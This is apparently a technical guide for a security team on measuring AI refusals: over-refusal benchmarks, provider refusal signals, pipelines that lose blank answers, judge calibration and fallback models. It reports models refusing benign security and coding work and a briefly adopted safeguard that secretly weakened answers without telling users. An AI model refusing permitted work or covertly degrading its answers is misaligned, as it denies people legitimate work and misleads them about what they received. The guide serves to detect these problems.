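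*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian et al., 2026), a benchmark for web vulnerabilities, comes closest to the twin design. The researchers built simple dummy websites with known flaws and asked agents to attack them. In one version the site had a local address, which suggests a test machine. In the other, the same site appeared under the address of a real organisation in government, healthcare, power or transport. Because the target was a dummy site in both versions, the researchers counted a refusal in the second as an over-refusal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 refused every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 13% of the time (±5 points).

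That margin comes from five trials of the same 20 challenges, so it covers variation between runs but not between sets of challenges. The refusals are also arguably prudent, because an agent that sees a hospital's web address has some reason to stop. Jones and colleagues think it should check where the address actually leads before deciding. In a harder mode, they placed the flaws inside real production websites, where they wanted agents to refuse. Six of the eight models refused at most 5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never refused there, though it had refused all of the dummy sites, so a test with only the dummy sites would have made it look far too strict.

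xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 reports the most flattering numbers. On HackerBench, the company's internal set of security tasks, Grok 4.6 refused 0.0% of benign requests, as did Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, while GPT-5.5 refused 1.1%. xAI corrected its HackerBench results five days after publishing the card, so older copies may show other figures.

GPT-5.6 Sol refused 0.0% of benign requests in HackerBench but 44% of safe requests in *CyberDualEval*. The difference is understandable because HackerBench puts borderline and dual-use requests among those a model should refuse, which leaves only the easiest cases as benign. The benign set may also be small. If GPT-5.5's 1.1% was a single refusal, the set has about 90 items, and a score of zero would be compatible with a true refusal rate of up to 4%.

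| Test set | What it contains | Main gap for security text |
|---|---|---|
| *OR-Bench* | 80,000 machine-written prompts on ten topics | Single prompts, mostly on other subjects |
| *FalseReject* | 1,100 human-checked test prompts in 44 categories | Only prompts that some model had already refused |
| XSB and MS-XSB, by Yuan and colleagues | 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts; 30 scenarios of 20 prompts | Hardly any security text |
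| *ROK-FORTRESS* | 1,235 harmful prompts, each with a benign partner | National security in general |
| *CyberSecEval 2*, by Bhatt and colleagues | 750 borderline requests for code | No reading or summarising of documents |
| XSCode, from *PurpCode* | 589 short coding prompts with security keywords | The words of security work without the work |
| Web benchmark by Jones and colleagues | 20 attack challenges under two addresses, plus harder ones | Only attacks on websites |
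| HackerBench, by xAI | Internal security tasks, number not published | Dual-use requests count as harmful |
| *CyberDualEval*, by Saebo and colleagues | 430 vulnerable programs, three requests on each | One run per item; no published reports to summarise |

The team can't predict from any of these sets how many summaries it will lose. *CyberDualEval* is the best of them for current models and for work that involves finding or reproducing flaws. For anything else, a public set is more useful as a source of harmful items and a point of comparison for the team's own prompts.

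### One model, many rates

The published figures for Claude Fable 5 differ in both the material and the unit.

| Material | Unit | Refused or passed to another model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign prompts in 16 policy areas | Prompt | 0.01% | Anthropic |
| Vulnerability fixing | Task | 0 of 200 | Compagna |
| Average use | Session | Under 5% | Anthropic |
| Ten general benchmarks | Task | About 8% | Artificial Analysis |
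| Terminal-Bench 2.1, coding in a command line | Trial | 20.9% | Anthropic |
| ExploitBench, writing browser exploits | Attempt | 407 of 410 | Anthropic |
| ProgramBench, rebuilding programs | Task | 200 of 200 | Vals AI |

The session figure is Anthropic's own estimate, as reported by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models. It is an average over all traffic, so it is little help in estimating the rate for a security team. The 8% that Artificial Analysis measured isn't a security rate either, because most of those cases were science questions. This suggests that the biology and chemistry classifiers were responsible for many of them.

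A refusal rate can look small or large depending on whether it is counted per request or per attempt. On ExploitBench, the safeguards flagged 99% of attempts, after 27 turns on average. If each turn was one request and the attempt ended at the flag, the classifier stopped about 4% of requests. Someone sending separate reports to be summarized needs the rate per request, while someone running an agent for hours needs the rate per attempt, because one block can ruin the whole job.

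Anthropic's 0.01% is far lower than the other rates in the table, but its test covered a wide range of sensitive subjects in single questions. The test also ran with the classifiers and the switch to a fallback model active, so a blocked request that Claude Opus 4.8 then answered may not have counted as a refusal. In another test, Anthropic gave a coding agent 61 benign and dual-use security requests, and the agent succeeded 99.64% of the time. That agent ran on Claude Mythos 5, which is Fable's underlying model without the classifiers. The result shows that trained refusals are rare, but it excludes the classifiers, which do most of the blocking. For the seven closed-weight models that Saebo and colleagues tested, providers' filters and fallbacks accounted for 99.5% of refusals.

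Even the same benchmark can give different refusal rates. Anthropic's 20.9% on Terminal-Bench comes from 89 tasks with five attempts each, or about 93 refusals in 445 trials. Vals AI, a company that runs its own model evaluations, got about 16%. If all 445 trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval around Anthropic's figure would be 17% to 25%, which excludes Vals AI's result. If the model instead refused the same tasks on every attempt, the effective sample would be 89 and the interval would be 14% to 30%, which includes it.

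The wider interval is the right one for predicting results on other command-line work. It doesn't explain the gap between the two evaluators if they used the same tasks, because then neither drew a new sample. Differences in the harness, the settings or the way of counting are more likely causes. Anthropic had recently changed its harness and found that the old one timed out 2.7 times as often at one setting. A run that times out early is less likely to include a refusal.

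Fable 5 refused none of Endor Labs' 200 tasks, which concerned real vulnerabilities, but refused all 200 tasks in ProgramBench, which concerns ordinary software. A security subject was evidently not enough to trigger a block. The Endor Labs prompts may also have looked more like normal programming than their subject suggests. Compagna mentions one task whose description left out the vulnerability's catalogue number, and others where the agent had to reconstruct missing code.

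### Testing an explanation with twins

ProgramBench gives an agent a compiled program and its documentation and asks it to write source code that behaves the same way. The agent has no internet access and no decompiler, which would recover code from the compiled file. The programs include everyday software such as the search tool ripgrep and the database SQLite. Vals AI guessed that one phrase in the system prompt had triggered the refusals. In its system card, Anthropic attributes the refusals to the task itself. It didn't report a separate ProgramBench score for Fable 5 because the cyber classifiers block a category that includes reconstructing a compiled program's behaviour.

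The 200 refusals don't show which of these explanations is right, because the phrase and the type of task were the same throughout. Anthropic's explanation is more plausible, since the company knows what it trained the classifiers to stop. But the phrase could still have contributed, for instance by raising a borderline score above the threshold.

Twins would separate the two. The evaluator would run each task in four versions, with and without the phrase, and with and without the compiled program:

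| | With the phrase | Without the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the program from the compiled file and documentation | The original, which Fable 5 refused | A refusal means the task is enough |
| Write the program from its documentation alone | A refusal means the phrase is enough | Fable 5 should answer |

If Fable 5 refuses only the original, the block depends on both the phrase and the compiled file. If it refuses all four versions, something else is causing the block, such as another part of the system prompt. The replacement phrase should give the agent the same instruction in other words, or the test would change the task as well as the vocabulary.

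Twenty tasks would be enough for a start because the original result was so uniform. If Fable 5 still refused all 20 without the phrase, the true refusal rate for that version would be at least 84%, and Vals AI's guess would not fully explain the refusals. If it refused none, the true rate would be at most 16%, and the phrase would clearly matter.

The answer would also affect whether these are over-refusals. If the task alone is enough to trigger a refusal, the classifier did what Anthropic intended, even though rebuilding ripgrep harms nobody. The policy isn't entirely clear, since Anthropic's post on the Fable 5 classifiers lists reverse engineering of malware as benign. If the phrase was necessary, the classifier was allowing or blocking the same work depending on the wording of the instructions.

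## How a missing answer passes for a result

Published refusal rates count only the refusals that somebody recognised, and in an ordinary pipeline some go unrecognised. For example, one of the 12 blank summaries might belong to report 87, a published account that describes a flaw in a file-transfer program and quotes the attackers' commands. The script sends the report to Claude Fable 5, and a safety classifier blocks it before the model writes anything. Report 87 is invented, but Anthropic documents the response it gets.

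### The refused response

The reply to a refused request has HTTP status 200 and all the usual fields, including a message ID and the model's name. In Anthropic's example, the content is an empty list, the stop reason is "refusal", and the usage is 412 input tokens and 0 output tokens. The stop details field holds a category such as "cyber" and a one-sentence explanation. The explanation's wording can change, so a script shouldn't search it for set phrases.

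The category can also be null, which means that the refusal fits none of Anthropic's named categories. Anthropic describes this value as permanent, so a label won't appear later. A script that recognises refusals by their category can mistake an uncategorised refusal for a normal answer. The stop details as a whole are null for a normal answer, so code that tolerates missing fields reads the category as null in both cases, although the stop reason still differs.

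### From the response to the spreadsheet

An overnight job of this size could well run as a batch, in which the script submits all 200 requests at once and collects the results later. Anthropic gives each item in a batch a result type, and report 87 comes back as "succeeded" because the server processed the request and returned a response. A job summary that counts result types will therefore list 200 successes and omit the refusal, which is recorded in the stop reason of the individual response.

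Other scripts stream the answer, receiving the text a few words at a time. The stop reason is null in the opening event and arrives only in a later event, after the text. If the classifier stops the summary of report 87 partway, a script that joins the text and ignores the closing events stores the fragment and misses the stop reason, "refusal".

The script can easily lose the stop reason when it turns the response into text for a cell. Anthropic publishes a short example function for answers that exceed the length limit. The function appends each reply's text, or an empty string if there is none, and requests more only if the reply stopped at the length limit. A refusal has a different stop reason, so the function finishes and returns an empty string. If the refusal comes on the second request, the function returns the first part of the answer as if it were the whole. In both cases, the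 rest of the program receives only text, without the stop reason. Anthropic advises developers to check the stop reason every time, and its main example handles refusals separately, but someone who copies only this function will miss refusals.

During analysis, many data tools read an empty cell as a missing value, and analysts often begin by dropping rows with missing values. If the team then rates the summaries for quality, the average covers 188 reports, and nothing in the cleaned file shows that there were originally 200.

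An evaluation is more likely to keep the row and pass it to a grader, often another language model that compares the answer with a marking scheme. The grader will usually mark an empty answer as a bad one. The same refusal therefore makes the model look better if the analysis drops the row and worse if the grader marks the blank.

The grader can also refuse. It has to read the item, including the attackers' commands, so a classifier may block that request too. The tested model has then written a summary, but the grade is missing. If the scoring code treats a missing grade as zero, a good summary gets a zero because the grader refused.

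Refusals are also easy to miss when one agent delegates work to others. Suppose a coordinating agent hands each report to a sub-agent, a separate model call with its own instructions, and writes the digest from whatever comes back. The sub-agent for report 87 meets a refusal and returns an empty string. The coordinating agent writes the digest without that report, and its own response ends with the normal stop reason, so anyone who checks only that response will miss the refusal. Setting a fallback model on the parent request doesn't help, because the setting does not carry over to model calls that a tool makes.

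On Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, checking the stop reason isn't always enough to detect a refusal. According to Anthropic, a refused turn can end with the stop reason "end_turn", the value for a normal ending. The stop details can also be null on a refused turn. Anthropic tells developers to check both fields and to treat the turn as refused if either has the type "refusal".

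### How other providers signal a block

A script that handles all of this correctly for one provider may fail with another. Google signals a block differently depending on the interface. According to Google's *Safety settings*, a block by a safety filter in the Interactions API produces HTTP error 400. For Gemini models on Google Cloud, *Safety and content filters* describes a normal response with the content cleared, and the sample Python code prints the missing text as "None". A team that moves from the Interactions API to Google Cloud therefore stops getting errors for blocked answers. Depending on how its script writes to the file, the cell may be empty or contain the word "None".

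OpenAI also has signals other than its "cyber_policy" error. The reference for its Responses API lists "content_filter" as one reason for an incomplete response and includes a separate output type for refusals that the model writes itself. A script that collects only the normal text would store a blank for such a refusal, whereas a trained refusal from Claude would put an apology in the cell. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company may also delay a stream while it runs extra checks, and if a check fails, the stream never begins and there is no output at all.

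Microsoft returns an error when its filter blocks a prompt. When the filter blocks an answer, Microsoft returns no content and a finish reason, its term for the stop reason. Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts models from several companies, lets customers add their own filters, called guardrails. When a guardrail blocks something, the stop reason becomes "guardrail_intervened", according to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*. The permitted values in AWS's *MessageStopEvent* also include "content_filtered" but not "refusal", so a script that searches for Anthropic's term will find no matches on Bedrock.

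| Service | What the caller receives | Is it an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, single requests | Status 200, stop reason "refusal", content empty or partial | No |
| Anthropic, batches | Item marked "succeeded", stop reason "refusal" | No |
| Anthropic, Managed Agents | Turn ends; "refusal" in the stop reason or the stop details | No |
| OpenAI, cyber safeguards | Error code "cyber_policy", sometimes mid-stream | Yes |
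| OpenAI, Responses API | Incomplete response with reason "content_filter", or a separate "refusal" output | No |
| Google, Interactions API | HTTP 400 with a code such as "safety"; a background job has status "failed" | Yes |
| Google, Gemini on Google Cloud | Blocked prompt: a block reason. Blocked answer: finish reason "SAFETY", no content | No |
| Microsoft, Azure | Blocked prompt: HTTP 400. Blocked answer: finish reason "content_filter", no content | Only for prompts |
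| AWS, Bedrock | Stop reason "guardrail_intervened" or "content_filtered" | No |

Google's adjustable filters are less likely than the others to stop a vulnerability report, because they are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models and none of their categories is specific to cybersecurity. A caller who has never switched them on is more likely to get a trained refusal from the model than a filter block.

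An error is easier to notice than a blank, but scripts are often written to catch every error and move on to the next item, so that one failure doesn't stop the whole run. If such a script writes an empty row for each error, a block by OpenAI looks the same as one by Anthropic.

### PeerRank: four refusals, then six blanks

PeerRank is a benchmark in which language models answer questions and grade one another's answers. Caura.ai, which sells AI governance tools, runs the benchmark and described two July 2026 runs in *Fable 5 out-fights every rival on the board* (2026). The refusals it identified were on biology questions, but a refused security question produces the same form of response.

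In the first run, the log listed 110 of 110 calls to Claude Fable 5 as successful, although some answers were empty. The pipeline had discarded the stop reasons. Caura.ai sent the questions again on a different day, kept the stop reasons, and found four refusals. The refused questions were how DNA differs from RNA, how mitosis differs from meiosis, how a cell divides, and how the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 works. Fable 5 answered the control questions, such as the chemical formula for water, in full.

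Each refusal had three output tokens and no text. Claude's ordinary empty replies have two or three tokens, so the token count would not have distinguished the refusals from them. The category was null in all four refusals, so Caura.ai could say only that they matched the subject of the biology safeguards, not which classifier had caused them. The repeat run also can't recover the stop reasons from the original run. But the same questions came back blank on two different days, so a random technical fault is unlikely.

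The second run had ten models and 200 questions, and this time the harness recorded the blanks. A new column in the results table listed six for Fable 5 and three for a DeepSeek model, with a note that a successful but empty response is typical of a safety refusal. But no later step used that column, so the other models still graded the blanks, at around 1 out of 10, and the harness included those grades in the averages.

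| Model | Mean grade | Head-to-head win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.48 | 65.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.44 | 63.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 8.35 | 67.1% |

Fable 5 had the highest win rate of the ten models but came third on the mean. In a head-to-head comparison, a blank counts as a loss, no worse than a narrow defeat. But a blank graded 1 lowers the mean much more than a narrow defeat would, because it scores over seven points below the model's average answer. Caura.ai predicts that Fable 5 would have come first without the blanks, and the arithmetic supports this. If all six blanks scored 1, its other 194 answers averaged about 8.58.

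Caura.ai did not check the stop reasons in the second run, so some of the six blanks may have had a cause other than refusal. Still, the pattern of grades suggests refusals. Fable 5 came first in creative and reasoning questions but ninth in factual knowledge, the category that would include biology questions. It also scored lower on the questions it had written, with a mean of 7.76 against 8.41 on the rest. Caura.ai suspects that Fable 5 wrote some biology questions and then refused to answer them.

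The company has a commercial interest in showing that safety filters are crude, and the article criticizes them harshly. This is a reason to discount its verdict on Anthropic's safeguards more than its counts. The article provides the questions and token numbers behind those counts, along with a note on what the second run did not check.

### Inspect's default

Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework developed by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), handles refusals much as PeerRank handles blanks. By default, it scores a refusal like any other answer. It labels Anthropic's refusals "content_filter", but UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that the item still goes on to scoring and typically gets zero, which is "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task".

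Suppose two models are asked to find a password hidden on a practice server. One searches for an hour and fails, while a classifier blocks the other's first request. Both score zero. That score is reasonable for both if the evaluation is meant to predict what a customer would get from the product. If it is meant to show what the models can do, the blocked model's zero is misleading, particularly in security, where a low score might suggest that a model poses little danger.

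Inspect's logs keep the stop reason for each response, but the score doesn't include it, and the score is what people usually copy into a results table. Inspect can also raise an error when a model refuses, but the user has to turn this option on. With the other settings at their defaults, the first refusal then stops the whole evaluation, which may be why the option is off by default. The option also applies to graders unless the user exempts them.

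Even with the option on, a refusal can go unnoticed. Evaluators often connect Inspect to an agent program that someone else wrote. If that program runs in the same process as Inspect and catches all errors from its model calls, it will also catch the refusal error and continue. If the program runs in a sandbox (an isolated environment), Inspect fails the item no matter how the program handles the error.

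### An answer weakened on purpose

In the cases so far, the provider sent some signal of the refusal, even if the software then threw it away. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, one of its safeguards was designed to give the user no signal. It applied to requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing the chips they run on. The original passage from the system card, which Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes at length, stated that the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would keep answering, but less effectively. The passage named three possible methods:

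- **Prompt modification** changes the text that the model receives.
- **Steering vectors** shift the model's internal numbers as it works, to push its output in a chosen direction.
- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** changes the model's behaviour by training a small number of weights.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The safeguards for cybersecurity and biology remained visible, so the policy did not apply to security text such as report 87.

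A weakened answer would have contained text, come from the model the user requested, and presumably had the normal stop reason. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) describes what this meant for a developer who trains small models for a travel app. If Claude gave bad advice, the developer could not tell whether the model was confused, the problem had no solution, or a hidden restriction had applied.

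Evaluators would have had the same difficulty. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics worried the restrictions would keep academic researchers from benchmarking the model. The safeguard affected only a small share of traffic, but a benchmark about training infrastructure consists largely of the requests it targeted, so the score could have reflected the safeguard more than the model's ability.

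*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic gave a practical reason for the secrecy. A visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand people trying one wording after another until something gets through. Anthropic could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and ship it sooner, with very few false positives. Those are advantages, but users can't report a false positive they can't see, so outsiders had no way to check that the rate was low.

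The policy lasted about a day. Late on 10 June, after researchers and developers had protested, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic's system card, revised on 11 June, describes the replacement. In the company's apps, a flagged request goes to a Claude Opus model and the user sees a notice. The API blocks the request by default and returns a category, as it does for cybersecurity.

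An Anthropic spokesperson warned that with the change, users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The change is probably still worthwhile for someone who runs a pipeline, because they can find a visible refusal and send that row to another model. The critics had learned of the hidden limits from one paragraph in a 319-page document. Without that paragraph, their only evidence would have been unexplained weak answers.

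A model can also give weak answers about security without any such policy, as when some of the student defenders got generic guidance. If the model had answered report 87 with three vague sentences about keeping software up to date, the team would have counted 189 summaries instead of 188.

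## Detecting missing and substituted answers

A request may be blocked, politely refused, or answered by a fallback model, which is a second model that answers requests the first one declined. These outcomes leave different traces, so no single check finds them all. The table lists eight checks in the order to build them.

| Check | Loss it catches | Loss it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Give every item one outcome | Items that crash, vanish or drop out of a later step | Items with the wrong outcome |
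| 2. Read the stop reason first | Blocks that arrive as successful responses | Refusals the model writes itself |
| 3. Look for refusals in the text | Apologies and deflections stored as answers | Vague answers that never mention refusing |
| 4. Test for weakened answers | Short, generic or incomplete answers | Complete answers of lower quality |
| 5. Record which model answered | Answers from a fallback model | Answers that are missing altogether |
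| 6. Send control items | Faults that affect the whole run | Refusals of particular items |
| 7. Make refusals raise an error | Refusals that nobody looks for in the log | Refusals in prose, or hidden by a retry or fallback |
| 8. Compare refusals with fallback answers | Refused requests that no fallback model answered | Refusals in prose |

### Count every item

In a hypothetical evaluation, a team sends 1,000 security items to one model, with no fallback model. The team keeps a ledger, a table with one row per item and a column for the outcome. Before sending anything, the script creates all the rows and marks them "pending". If it added a row only when a reply arrived, a crash could leave an item out of the table with no sign that it was missing.

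At the end of the run, the ledger shows 940 normal endings, 38 refusals, 12 errors and 10 answers cut off at the length limit. These add up to 1,000, and no row is pending. The team should also compare the item IDs with the original list, because one duplicated item and one lost item would still give the right total. Retries belong in a separate log of calls, since an item that times out twice before the model answers has three calls but only one outcome.

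The team can repeat the comparison after each later step. If the grader should receive all 940 normal endings but returns 935 grades, five items disappeared in between.

### Read the stop reason first

The script should work out each outcome from the stop reason before it looks at the text, because some refusals contain text and some normal endings contain none. The stop reasons that Anthropic lists for Claude fit into a ledger like this:

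| Stop reason | Outcome |
|---|---|
| "end_turn" or "stop_sequence" | Normal ending, or "empty" if there is no text |
| "max_tokens" or "model_context_window_exceeded" | Cut off |
| "refusal" | Refused |
| "tool_use" or "pause_turn" | Unfinished, so the script has to continue the exchange |
| Anything else | Unrecognised, so someone has to investigate |

The last row guards against future changes. One of Anthropic's example functions treats any value it doesn't list as an ordinary answer, which works with the current values but could let a new kind of block pass unnoticed.

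Scripts that use several providers need a longer list. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has three values for blocked output: "contentFiltered", "guardrailIntervened" and "refusal". All three can count as "refused" in the ledger, with the original value in a second column because the remedy may differ. An error can also be a refusal, as with OpenAI's "cyber_policy" code. The 12 errors in the example are all timeouts and server faults, not refusals.

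### Find refusals written as prose

The 940 normal endings still include refusals that the model wrote in its own words. Suppose someone reads all 940 replies and finds 27.

| Outcome | First count | After reading the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Real answer | 940 | 913 |
| Refusal in prose | 0 | 27 |
| Refusal by stop reason | 38 | 38 |
| Error | 12 | 12 |
| Cut off | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

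The refusal rate rises from 3.8% to 6.5%. Few teams can read this many replies after every run, so most use a program that searches for set phrases or a language model that judges them.

*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared these methods on 200 replies from 32 models that the researchers had asked to design toxins. Two people labelled each reply and settled their disagreements. A list of 31 phrases, such as "I cannot", missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined indirectly. GPT-4o found far more without special training. The SORRY-Bench judge, a smaller model trained for the task, found slightly more than GPT-4o but wrongly flagged more real answers as refusals. The researchers chose it anyway because it ran cheaply on their own hardware.

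*PowerBench* (2026), a study of requests that shift power between people, tested a DeepSeek model as a judge of refusals on 60 replies. The judge detected 93% of the refusals and correctly classified 84% of the real answers. Because the sample contained just under 30 refusals, the true detection rate for refusals could be from the high 70s to 98%.

In the hand-checked sample from the competition study by Campbell and colleagues, the pattern-matching program found 93% of the refusals but passed only 73% of the real answers. Flagged replies made up half of that sample, far more than in the full set, which raises the first figure and lowers the second. Weighting the sample to match the full set gives about 64% and 95%, much closer to the phrase list's figures. Flagged replies also made up half of the *PowerBench* sample, so its two figures probably need a similar adjustment if refusals are rare.

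The last two columns of the table apply each method's error rates to the ledger.

| Method | Refusals found | Real answers passed | Found among the 27 | Wrongly flagged among the 913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list, *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | 56.4% | 96.2% | 15 | 34 |
| GPT-4o, same study | 89.4% | 98.1% | 24 | 17 |
| SORRY-Bench judge, same study | 92.6% | 87.7% | 25 | 112 |
| DeepSeek judge, *PowerBench* | 93% | 84% | 25 | 146 |
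| Patterns, Campbell and colleagues, reweighted | 64.3% | 95.1% | 17 | 44 |

GPT-4o is the best choice here if these rates hold for security text, which nobody has shown. A reviewer would find 24 of the 27 refusals by reading only 41 flagged replies. The phrase list is free to run and still useful as a first pass, but it would leave 12 refusals among the answers.

Some of the remaining errors are disagreements about what counts as a refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on the 401 of 450 replies where all three annotators agreed, a trained classifier, WildGuard, matched their label 96.3% of the time, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching. On all 450, WildGuard matched the majority label 89.5% of the time. In one disputed reply, a model asked about bed bugs said that as an AI it couldn't give specific pest control advice, then offered general information.

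A written rule settles many such cases. *PowerBench* told its judge to consider whether the reply completed the task and to ignore its tone. Under that rule, a nightly summary that opens with a warning about misuse but then summarises the whole report would count as an answer. Asking the judge whether a reply is a refusal, yes or no, before asking what kind also helps. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that a model judge matched the human yes-or-no label on 95 of 100 replies. In *RefusalBench*, three judges gave three different answers about the type of refusal in 257 cases, but the study concluded that in 256 of them the judges did not dispute that the reply was a refusal.

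A safety filter can also block the judge. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, one judge's filter disproportionately blocked it from judging replies that violated those rights, which left verdicts missing for the violations it was meant to detect. DataRobot's *safety_refusal*, a test module for agents, marks an item as inconclusive when a filter blocks the judge, instead of scoring it zero. The ledger needs a similar outcome for items without a verdict, and the judge's calls need the same stop-reason check as the model's.

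People should read a sample of the unflagged replies as well as the flagged ones. With GPT-4o as judge, 899 replies would remain unflagged. If someone read 100 of them and found no refusals, the upper bound of the Wilson interval for the refusal rate would still be 3.7%, or about 33 refusals in the 899.

### Correct for the judge's mistakes

On a run too large for anyone to read all the flagged replies, the team can still estimate how many are refusals. It needs the judge's sensitivity, the share of refusals it finds, and its specificity, the share of real answers it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

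*r* = (*f* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

Here *f* is the share of replies the judge flags, *s* is its sensitivity, *c* is its specificity and *r* is the estimated true refusal rate. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 8% of replies, the estimate is (0.08 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1), or about 5.7%.

The formula estimates the number of refusals from the number of flags. If 57 of 1,000 replies are refusals, the judge flags about 51 of them. It also wrongly flags 3% of the other 943 replies, or about 28, so more than a third of the roughly 80 flags are mistakes.

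The sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a hand-labelled calibration set. For *n* replies in the run, *m*₁ labelled refusals and *m*₀ labelled real answers, the standard error of *r* is approximately

√(*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *r*)²*c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *r*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

and the 95% interval is *r* plus or minus 1.96 times that. With 1,000 replies and 100 labelled examples of each kind, the interval is 5.7% plus or minus 4.1 percentage points. Lee and colleagues add an adjustment for small samples, which takes its lower end almost to zero.

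Most of this uncertainty comes from the specificity. About 94% of the replies are real answers, so a small change in the share that the judge wrongly flags makes a large difference. Labelling 300 more real answers would cut the margin to 2.7 points, while labelling 300 more refusals would hardly change it. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten examples of each kind first, then using the results to decide which kind to label next.

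The correction estimates a rate but can't tell which replies are refusals, so the team still has to find the missing summaries some other way. It also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to only a little more than 1, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). If the judge in the example flagged only 2% of replies, the estimate would be negative, because false alarms alone should produce about 3%.

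Using one calibration set for several models assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes on each, which is doubtful if one model says "I can't help with that" and another changes the subject. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relied on a similar assumption in a different task when it applied error rates from 164 hand-labelled pairs of review comments to 65,704 pairs. For security work, it is safest to label replies from every model and from each main type of task, because a judge that handles log summaries well may mistake warnings in a malware report for the model's own.

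If the team picks equal numbers of flagged and unflagged replies for the calibration sample, it also has to weight them back to their real proportions before calculating sensitivity and specificity. Without that step, using the competition study's sensitivity of 93% and specificity of 73% in the formula would turn its 12.2% of flagged prompts into a refusal rate of about minus 22%.

### Look for weakened answers

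A reply can avoid every refusal phrase and still leave out what the reader needs. The simplest test is to compare each summary's length with those of summaries of similar reports and have the script flag the shortest few per cent. This catches a single sentence about keeping software up to date but misses three paragraphs of the same advice.

Requiring specific fields is a stronger test. The prompt could require each summary to give the affected product, the vulnerable versions, the fixed version and whether attackers are using the flaw. A missing field doesn't prove that the model withheld information, because some reports don't give a fixed version. The prompt can ask for "not stated" in such cases, and a script or a person can then search the original report for the value. If the report gives a version number, a summary with "not stated" in that field is deficient whatever the cause.

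A model judge is less reliable here than at spotting outright refusals. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of requests to get around unjust or absurd rules, compared a judge with two human reviewers on 200 replies. The judge and the reviewers agreed closely on whether a reply helped, deflected or refused, but the judge labelled many replies as "engagement" where the reviewers saw none. When the judge labelled a reply as having no engagement, the reviewers' consensus was the same 96% of the time. If the same holds for security summaries, a team can usually act on a judge's verdict that a reply contains nothing useful, but it should check some of the replies the judge approves.

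Neutral twin prompts can help separate deliberate vagueness from inability. If summaries leave out the fixed version for 9 of 50 original reports but only 1 of their twins, the attack vocabulary is a likely cause. If summaries of both the originals and the twins leave it out equally often, the model may be bad at extracting version numbers, or the topic may be making it cautious. Twins double the number of calls, so it makes sense to run them on a sample when tests that need fewer calls show a change.

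### Record which model answered

A substituted answer can pass every test described so far, because a fallback model may write an excellent summary. The ledger therefore needs one column for the model requested and another for the model that answered.

On the Claude API, the response's model field normally names the model that answered. When the requested model declines, the content also includes a fallback block that marks where one model takes over from the other. The "usage.iterations" field lists every attempt, and an entry of type "fallback_message" means a fallback model ran. That model may also have refused, so Anthropic's sample code counts an answer as coming from a fallback only if the stop reason isn't "refusal".

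Substituted answers are easier to miss in later turns of a conversation. For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic can send the next turns straight to the model that answered. These turns have no fallback block, because no model declined them. Suppose the requested model declines the fifth turn of a 30-turn agent run and the fallback model answers everything from then on. The fallback model has written 26 of the 30 turns, but a script that counts fallback blocks finds only one. The script should check every turn for the "fallback_message" entry. The routing isn't guaranteed, so the requested model may also resume answering partway through the conversation.

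Streaming can also cause a script to record the wrong model. If the requested model declines after it has begun to write, the fallback model continues from the partial text, and the finished answer contains text from both models. The opening event names only the requested model, so a script that relies on that event will credit the whole answer to the requested model. The fallback block and the usage record at the end of the stream give the correct information.

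Inspect records which model was requested and which model answered for each response, including turns with no fallback block. It also counts the fallbacks for each test item. According to UK AISI, that count includes calls by sub-agents and graders, so a count above zero doesn't necessarily mean that a fallback model wrote the answer. The detailed record shows which requested model each fallback replaced.

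Inspect's page states that the API doesn't report the refusal category when a fallback model answers, but Anthropic's current page shows the category inside the fallback block, with "cyber" in its example. Anthropic runs the API, so its description is the better guide to what the response contains. Inspect's page may describe an older version of the API, or only what Inspect reads from the response. A team that needs the category should save the raw response from one real fallback and check whether the category is there. Even if Anthropic's page is correct, the category can be null, and turns that go straight to the fallback model have no fallback block to contain it.

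### Send control items

Every run should include a few harmless controls, such as a short report about a printer fault, that should always produce an answer. If they come back blank, the cause is probably a fault in the script, an expired key or a restriction on the whole account. Five controls are enough to show that every request is failing, but they can't detect a filter that blocks 4% of vulnerability reports.

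The team also needs an input that should trigger a refusal, to check that the script records it correctly. Anthropic used to publish a test string for this, which appears in a 2025 copy of its documentation but not on the current page. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, reports that the string stopped triggering refusals by May 2026. An old test that sends the string and checks only that the script doesn't crash will now pass without testing a refusal.

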